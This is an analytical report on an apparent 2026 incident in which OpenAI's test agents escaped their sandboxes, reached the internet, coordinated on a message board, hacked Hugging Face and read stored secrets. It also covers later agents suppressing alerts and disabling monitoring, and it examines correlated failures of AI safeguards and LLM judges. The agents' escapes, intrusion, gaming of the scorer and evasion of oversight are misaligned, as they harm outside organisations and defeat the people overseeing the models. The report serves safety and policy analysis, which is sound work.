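OpenAI's repair on 5 and 6 July was quick and competent but limited. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaws it had found and reported one of them to JFrog. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board. Agents' first attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, agents reached the internet by another route, and that afternoon they started a new message board. OpenAI had fixed specific weaknesses, but it was still giving persistent agents impossible tasks and still not monitoring their reasoning.

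Warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, as Perrow said of Three Mile Island. Strange behaviour is expected in a hacking test, so a security team may see many alerts about it. OpenAI has not published how many its staff handled. The difficulty of picking out a warning at the time is a better excuse for the responders on 27 June than for the company as a whole, which by 5 July had two earlier reports about the same service.

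The delay also affected the models. OpenAI trained the internal research model during the weeks when agents could already use the message board and reach the internet. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that such behaviour became more common during one run. Continuing to train after the escapes in May therefore probably made the model more likely to look for other weaknesses in the sandbox.

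### How the breach came to light

Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data had been affected.

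At that point agents were still active inside OpenAI's own research network. The alert that finally led to a halt came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its breach, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

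OpenAI and the outside investigators differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI said at first that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR found that agents could already produce the required answers within hours of starting the message board. Their written reasoning was mostly about the automated scorer. They expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack. Letting agents report that a task was impossible, and rewarding them for stopping, might have done more.

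### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claimed that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. When OpenAI later ran the test's hacking tasks through its filters, the filters flagged them. In preliminary experiments, the reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. The standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI also said that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

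The claim about filters is plausible, and METR, which did not test it, also thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. But the claim is little help in making this kind of test safe, because the test can't run with those filters on. A hundredfold reduction is less impressive for thousands of agents than for one. It would cut the 700 agents that joined the attack to about seven, and a single agent started the main message board. This is only a rough guide, because with so few agents involved, the others might never have joined.

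The monitoring claim is more relevant, because OpenAI could have run the monitors during the test. However, the company had improved them for the investigation using what it knew about this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, it would detect the same incident much more easily than a new one. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them, and on 27 June a tool raised an alert and people traced it to the agents, but the run continued.

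### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days at its offices. OpenAI set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the May escapes, the later compromise of OpenAI's own network, and the company's plan for preventing a repeat. Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, added in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

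OpenAI could remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. The reviewers said that, apart from cases they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They needed the models because three people could not read all of the roughly 1,300 records, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that had taken part in the attack, did much of the analysis. METR said that these agents made mistakes and that it could not rule out that they had been deliberately deceptive.

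METR's findings about how the agents behaved are still the best independent evidence, but nobody outside OpenAI has published an investigation of why staff let the tests continue. After Chernobyl, the IAEA took six years to correct the first Soviet account. OpenAI has been much more open than the Soviet authorities were, and its account is unflattering in places, but it is still describing its own decisions.

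### OpenAI's changes and what followed

OpenAI's main security lesson was that safeguards must be independent of one another and that none should be assumed fully reliable. It has moved risky work into more strongly isolated sandboxes, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set around the wider system. It removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes and is isolating or replacing the other services they share. It also paused some training of its newest models while it tested its defences. It is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents.

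OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This may be the most valuable change, because in June a run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also setting out who has the authority to halt a test, which suggests that this was unclear before.

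A later incident raises doubts about how well the rule works. On 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported the state's claim that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

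Both episodes appear in a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and wants a court to order changes. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. These incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the state also alleges OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

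In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Reporting rules may not cover such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European Union rules requiring serious incidents to be reported apply to models on the market, but the model behind most of this attack was never for sale.

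### Comparison with the nuclear accidents

| | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | The same rods controlled the reactor and shut it down | One flood could reach most generators or their switchboards | Sandboxes relied on one package service |
| Earlier warning | Specialists knew of the rod defect from 1983 | TEPCO calculated a 15.7-metre tsunami in 2008 | Staff saw agents reach the internet in May |
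| Mistaken belief | A scram would shut the reactor down | Unit 1's condenser was still cooling it | The repaired service would contain the agents |
| Harm | A destroyed reactor, an abandoned town, many thyroid cancers | Three melted cores, deaths during evacuation | Stolen credentials and private data, no deaths |

The closest match is between Artifactory, the service that all of OpenAI's sandboxes used, and the switchboards at Fukushima Daiichi, which flooded and made two dry generators useless. The sandboxes were otherwise separate from one another, as were the generators. In both cases, counting the separate units would have made the system look safer than it was.

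The repair in early July also resembles TEPCO's response to its 2002 tsunami estimate, which was to raise its pump motors to suit the new figure. Both organisations protected against the problem they had just measured and assumed too readily that the next one would be no worse.

Chernobyl is a weaker match. Its staff also ran a test with a safety system disconnected, but that system would not have prevented the accident, whereas monitoring might well have stopped OpenAI's agents. Chernobyl's emergency shutdown itself did harm, while stopping OpenAI's tests was safe, though nobody did it soon enough.

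OpenAI had better evidence than TEPCO and a faster remedy. Its staff had watched the isolation fail and could have paused the tests the same day, whereas TEPCO had a disputed forecast of a flood that nobody had seen at the site, and a seawall would have taken about four years. But TEPCO had almost three years to act on its calculation, while the breach at OpenAI came less than seven weeks after staff first saw the isolation fail.

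After engineers blocked their first way in, OpenAI's agents looked for a second, which a flood doesn't do. A record of past failures is therefore less useful for AI tests than for nuclear plants, because closing one known weakness can send the agents to another. But an agent stops working when its operators shut down the computers it runs on, while a reactor keeps producing heat after a scram. That advantage lasts only while the operators know what the agents are doing and control all of those computers.

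The harm was also far smaller. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the hacking tests. The incident was closer in severity to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse than to the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Part of the reason was that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access a week before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Many of the agents' runs had also ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and this may have contributed. Hugging Face's defences were independent of OpenAI's safeguards, which were not independent of one another. But OpenAI had not planned to rely on those defences, and a target with a weaker security team might not have noticed the intrusion.

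## AI safeguards that can fail together

After the July breach, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had to be independent of one another. Its sandboxes had shared a package service, a dependency that an engineer could find on a network diagram. Safeguards that are AI models, or methods for training them, can also share weaknesses that no diagram shows, such as a mistake all the models tend to make.

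### The case for several imperfect safeguards

The International AI Safety Report, the main international review of AI safety research, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports using several safeguards at once. Its *Second Key Update* (2025) described developers as adopting defence in depth, so that the failure of one safeguard would do less harm. The 2026 edition also supports this approach and, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, describes safeguards at three stages: training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking its use after release. A filter may stop a request that the model should have refused, and tracking may reveal misuse that the filter missed.

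The 2026 edition also warns that pre-release tests don't always predict how a system will behave in use, which is a reason to keep some safeguards in place after release. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report concludes that layered safeguards, better detection tools and stronger institutions outside the AI companies will be necessary.

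The report illustrates the idea with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, its holes are the cases it misses, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accepted this argument for layers and asked how often the holes would line up. In one example they gave, several holes lined up. Researchers had built a model that misbehaved only when its instructions contained a secret trigger. Training it on human ratings, examples of good behaviour and deliberately difficult requests did not remove the misbehaviour, even when the methods were combined. All three probably failed because they correct behaviour that appears during training, and the misbehaviour did not appear without the trigger.

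### Ten techniques and one shared condition

Suppose a developer can choose between one safety technique that fails 1% of the time and ten that each fail 10% of the time. Any one of the ten can prevent harm by itself. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one of them. Dung and Mai used these two extremes to show how much the protection from combined techniques depends on whether their failures are correlated.

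A small shared weakness is enough to lose most of the benefit. Suppose that some condition has a 1% chance of arising and defeats all ten techniques when it does. The chance that all of them fail is then:

0.01 + 0.99 × q¹⁰

Here q is each technique's chance of failing when the condition is absent. For each technique to fail 10% of the time overall, q must be about 9.1%. The second term is then about one in 26 billion, so the total is 1%. That is 100 million times the figure for independent techniques, and no better than the single technique that fails 1% of the time.

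With the same shared condition, two techniques would reduce the risk from 10% to 1.8%, and a third would reduce it to just under 1.1%. The other seven would make almost no difference, as with the extra generators in the beta-factor model. Nuclear analysts can use decades of records to estimate how often generators fail together, but nobody has comparable records of safeguards failing on very advanced AI, so the 1% here is only an illustration.

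### Seven techniques compared

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques that try to make a model safe through its training or design:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written rules.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, which may learn the intended behaviour without copying all the supervisor's mistakes.
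- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task into easier parts for weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the combined result.

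They then considered seven conditions that might defeat these techniques. Developers might reject a technique because of its drawbacks, which often include a less capable model. AI might become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims. Several models might collude against their supervisors. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Checking a piece of work might be about as hard as doing it. Finally, good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations.

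In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique, and a question mark means that Dung and Mai were unsure.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost too high | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme or sudden progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
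| Early deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Collusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking too hard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Poor carry-over from training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to add to today's models, but they have nearly the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation match in every row of the table. Human feedback differs only on collusion, because it uses no second model. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge amount of text, and all three depend on somebody judging its work correctly. A developer who uses all three therefore gets less protection than three safeguards with different weaknesses would provide.

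Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, poor carry-over from training, so Dung and Mai recommended research on combining them. Scientist AI shares no definite weakness with the three cheap techniques. But it would require a different way of building AI, so a developer may not be able to add it to an existing model. Its main weakness is its high cost, which makes companies less likely to use it but doesn't make it fail in use.

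The table is only a rough guide. It contains no probabilities, so two techniques may share a weakness to something that never happens. The entries for iterated amplification also conflict with the paper's text, where Dung and Mai wrote that models working on separate parts of a task might deceive or collude. In their conclusions, they treated early deception as a possible threat to five of the seven techniques, all except debate and Scientist AI.

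The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which companies rely on heavily and which may have different weaknesses. The comparison is a good reason not to count similar training methods as separate layers, but it can't show how independent a company's whole set of safeguards is.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers tested a similar assumption about independence in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The system runs all the programs and uses the majority's answer. If the teams make different mistakes, the majority should nearly always be right.

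The best-known test appears in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that used radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 finished versions passed 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on another million.

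The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. To find out whether they failed independently, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more should fail on the same input by chance:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs had failed independently, their separate failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together in about 127 of a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

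About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and in the early analysis every shared fault affected programs from both universities. For example, programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer left out one of these cases. The programmer with the most experience in real-time systems also made some of the same mistakes as others.

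Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Another possibility is that ordinary testing removes individual slips but leaves misunderstandings that many people share. If so, safeguards that have passed many tests may have fewer weaknesses, but a larger proportion of those weaknesses may be shared.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The programs in the experiment were short, and Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the method could be less reliable than a calculation based on independence would predict, not that it was useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli found that tests can't confirm independence in software at extremely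 low failure rates, the same problem Downer described in airliners.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers and the same specification. Five coding systems, using 23 models, wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Programs in different languages and from different companies often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs calculated the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller.

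Voting still reduced failures. The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. Groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

Most of the remaining failures seem to have come from one shared fault. In total, 5,452 groups failed at least once. If each had failed on the same 419 inputs, the average over all the groups would be 132 failures, almost exactly the measured figure. Voting had removed nearly all the mistakes unique to one program but almost none of those caused by the shared fault.

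### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many AI safeguards use one language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to check another's work. Two studies in 2025 measured how often these models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions.

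| Collection | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a low standard for comparison. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, so even two people who had never met would choose the same one more often than chance. But Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same errors, even after accounting for whether they shared a developer.

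They also tested how this would affect job applicants. Twenty models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and in a simulated market each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms used randomly chosen models, around 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't measure error alone. But it shows that multiplying the firms' rejection rates can greatly underestimate the chance that 20 different models all reject the same applicant.

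Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a value of one means complete agreement. The measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each answer. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. A developer who replaces every model in a system with a better one may therefore get fewer mistakes overall but more mistakes that all the models share.

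Both studies relied mainly on exam-style questions. Recognising that an agent is stealing a password is a different task from answering a chemistry question, so safety failures could be more or less correlated than the studies found. The studies give more reason to doubt that safeguards fail independently than to expect any particular correlation between their failures.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

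Developers sometimes ask several models to judge an answer and use the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges such a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated and one if they always coincide. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

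All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, far less often than independent judges would be when unanimous. On two of Kohli's three main sets of questions, the best single judge was clearly more accurate than the majority vote, and on the third they were almost equally accurate.

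The items were often ambiguous, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But disagreement among people on each item explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Larger panels gave similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimated that 32 judges were worth about two votes on the same kind of task. It also reported that a panel became more accurate when some of its six best models were replaced by models ranked 15th to 32nd, because the best ones had largely duplicated one another.

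*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar advantage in mixing different models. Leading commercial models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as models within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The gain was smaller on a set of safety comparisons, from 2.0 to 3.1.

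### Where the shared weaknesses come from

Common training data is an obvious possible cause of the correlation, since most developers use large amounts of the same public text, but the studies could not isolate its effect. The 1986 programmers made shared mistakes without any such training, so some of the correlation probably comes from the problems themselves. If so, training two safeguards on separate data might reduce the overlap in their errors without removing it.

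Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were also more likely to choose the same wrong answer, by about 7 percentage points in the larger collection and 2 in the smaller. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points in the larger one. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product descriptions for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Buying a second model from another supplier therefore helps, but much of the correlation remains.

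When one model checks another that resembles it, the checker marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this came from differences in accuracy, but a weaker link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model right 67% of the time.

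Safeguards that share infrastructure can fail together even if their models make different mistakes. For example, two monitors that run on the same server will both stop if it fails. Safeguards can also fail together if they share a definition of harm. If a company's written policy omits a danger, the training examples, filters and human reviews based on it may all miss that danger.

Two safeguards can even do much the same thing. Goel and colleagues gave the example of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse requests, but a later study found that the two worked in similar ways. A developer who counted them as separate layers would have overestimated the protection.

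### When partly correlated safeguards still help

The usual reply to all this is that safeguards don't have to be independent to be worth having. If two safeguards each fail with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is φ, the chance that both fail is:

p² + φp(1 − p)

The following table uses p = 10% and the correlations that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured. Those correlations came from judges comparing answers, so they only illustrate what might happen with safeguards.

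| Relationship between the two safeguards | Correlation | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Leading model and open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Always fail together | 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.42, the second safeguard still halves the risk, so the reply is right that a correlated layer can be worth adding. But a developer who multiplied the two failure rates would report a risk of 1%, about a fifth of the true figure, and the error grows with every added layer.

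By the same arithmetic, a weaker second safeguard can reduce joint failures more than a stronger one. If the second safeguard fails 20% of the time instead of 10%, but its failures have a correlation of only 0.07 with the first's, both fail about 2.8% of the time. That is less often than with the stronger but more similar safeguard.

These calculations assume that any one safeguard can stop the harm by itself. But in a majority vote, several judges who share a mistake can outvote one who is right, which is how Kohli's panels could do worse than their best member. Voting can still help, as it did for the AI-written programs and in *SynthAVE*, whose panel was more accurate than any of its judges.

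If any one safeguard can block a request, the others can't override it, but more harmless requests get blocked. Ten filters that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests will together block about 18%, if their errors are independent. A company might then make each filter less strict, which would reduce protection. It might also release a riskier model because it has more safeguards. Sagan warned that organisations may take more risks when they feel well protected.

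Adding layers also can't reduce the risk below the chance of a condition that defeats them all. In the earlier example with ten techniques, an eleventh with the same weakness would leave the risk at 1%. If the eleventh still worked nine times in ten under the condition that defeated the others, it would reduce the risk to 0.1%. To choose such a technique, a developer has to know which condition defeats the others, and the available research has only begun to identify candidates.

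The measured correlations are also averages over fixed sets of questions. They are a reasonable guide to how often two safeguards would miss the same ordinary mistake, but they are much less useful for an agent that keeps trying until something works, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Such an agent may spend most of its attempts on the few cases that both safeguards miss.

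## Planning for AI safeguards to fail

An AI agent that keeps trying to get past its safeguards may find a weakness they all share, so developers also need plans in case the safeguards all fail together. The nuclear industry made such plans after its accidents. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed similar measures for AI: removing the hazard, stopping work after small incidents, bringing in independent reviewers, requiring a written argument that a system is safe, and preparing for a loss of control.

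David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained in October 2026 why he had left the company and called for the kind of rigour expected at a nuclear plant. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed OpenAI's culture and its rush from one launch to the next, rather than a missing rule. If he is right, these proposals may achieve less than intended, because most of them are rules.

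### Removing the hazard

The most valuable repair to the RBMK made the reactor itself less prone to a runaway reaction. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) took a similar lesson from Chernobyl, that adding safety devices to an inherently unsafe design is not enough. They thought AI companies were making this mistake. A language model gains most of its skills from a vast collection of text, and developers train it to behave well only afterwards. A cleverly worded request or further training can undo the good behaviour.

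One proposal was to rewrite the training text so that a model learns values and skills together. A single first-person narrator would recount everything, so *Moby Dick* might begin with "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". A kind grandfather might explain forestry while teaching care for the land. Simple definitions of honesty would come long before difficult ethical dilemmas. There is far too much text for people to rewrite, so an existing model would do it.

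The paper contains no experiments. Its method also has a common cause of failure, because one model would rewrite every page and its flaws could spread through all of the new model's training. Aydin and colleagues answered that the rewriting model would work in a closed setting, where no malicious user could corrupt it. But OpenAI's agents misbehaved in July without a malicious user. Aydin and colleagues also concede that the method might not be enough alone, in which case it could serve as an additional layer of security. That would be a sensible use, but the method would no longer remove the hazard.

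A closer match to a safe reactor would be an AI system that becomes less powerful as it goes wrong. In most reactors, the chain reaction dies down by itself if the cooling water boils away. Nobody seems to have shown anything similar in AI. An agent that escapes its sandbox usually gains resources. Scientist AI, the proposed system without goals of its own, is perhaps the nearest idea.

Developers can already remove some of an agent's access. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it would train its most capable models in environments with no connection to the live internet. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the safety of critical systems such as aircraft controls, gave a reason to prefer this kind of protection in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That is a much stronger argument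 than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely. Likewise, having no route to the internet is better than a filter that blocks nearly every attempt, provided there really is no route. The agent that escaped on 20 September got out through a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

The drawback is that agents need access to be useful. Inside the company, OpenAI relies more on training and monitoring, and staff can let models use the internet, internal messaging and company code. But a developer can still ask whether a task needs each kind of access, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended. In July the agents needed software packages, but not a service that also let them leave each other messages.

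### Letting small incidents stop work

Engineers had already seen the same type of valve stick open before Three Mile Island, and specialists had known since 1983 that the RBMK's control rods could add reactivity. *Invisible Risk* (Saarinen, 2026) compared the early nuclear industry with today's AI industry, found suppressed warnings in both, and recommended mandatory incident reporting.

California's law SB 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should report. Much other reporting is voluntary. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of misaligned behaviour and its own rules for disclosing them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one case, agents that were supposed to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent put them on the public internet. Under the new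 rules, researchers report incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI acknowledged that no industry-wide standard existed.

The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* shows the weakness of leaving disclosure to the company. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. It also knew that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki but did not disclose it, later saying that this was not a security incident. A rule of disclosing only security incidents would leave out many precursors to serious accidents, since the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did no serious harm either.

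In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wanted companies to count a model's attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This makes sense if the model may try again, because a blocked attempt can reveal that only one safeguard is still working.

After an incident, someone also has to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other fields and sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained an agent, contextual factors include its task and tools, and cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand or decide correctly. In the July breach, the main model's trained persistence was a system factor, the impossible tasks and shared package service were contextual factors, and the agents' mistaken belief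 about the scorer was a cognitive error. OpenAI's first repair dealt only with the package service.

Investigators need an agent's activity logs and written reasoning, which public incident databases usually lack, and they need to know that no agent has altered these records. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend keeping them in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also say developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Otherwise the model's faults could pass to later models even after developers had withdrawn it.

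People who know about a danger need to be able to stop the work. Months before the breach, two employees told OpenAI executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule. Under the September guidelines, any of several senior managers could veto a training run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

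The automatic pause is a better safeguard than the managers' veto, because managers may also have a launch date to meet. thezvi wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well. That would be closer to the practice on aircraft carriers, where any sailor could stop a landing.

Frequent false alarms could make such rules hard to keep. Suppose monitors watch 20,000 agents, two of which try to escape. If the monitors catch 90% of escape attempts and wrongly flag one harmless agent in 1,000, they will produce about 20 false alerts and, on average, 1.8 true ones. About eleven in twelve alerts would be false, and staff might start ignoring them. The RBMK's designers left one protection system partly manual because they feared unwanted shutdowns. But pausing an agent mostly just delays its work, so a developer can tolerate many more false alarms than a power station can.

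Incidents have stopped work at OpenAI, which paused some training for two weeks in August and halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A competitor that looks less carefully for incidents avoids these delays and the extra computing, which is an argument for making the rules apply to everyone.

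### Bringing in independent reviewers

Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and TEPCO sent its tsunami forecast to a committee with many members from power companies. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) used Juraku and Sugawara's account of Fukushima to warn that AI companies could overlook inconvenient risks in the same way. They were particularly concerned about systems that companies use only internally, which regulators can't see.

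In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for undermining safeguards, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. By comparison, three people reviewed the July breach and spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

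*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, praised the choice of organisations but said that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms may be a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but they would make it harder to explain why staff let the tests continue in June and July, since much of the evidence would probably come from conversations with employees.

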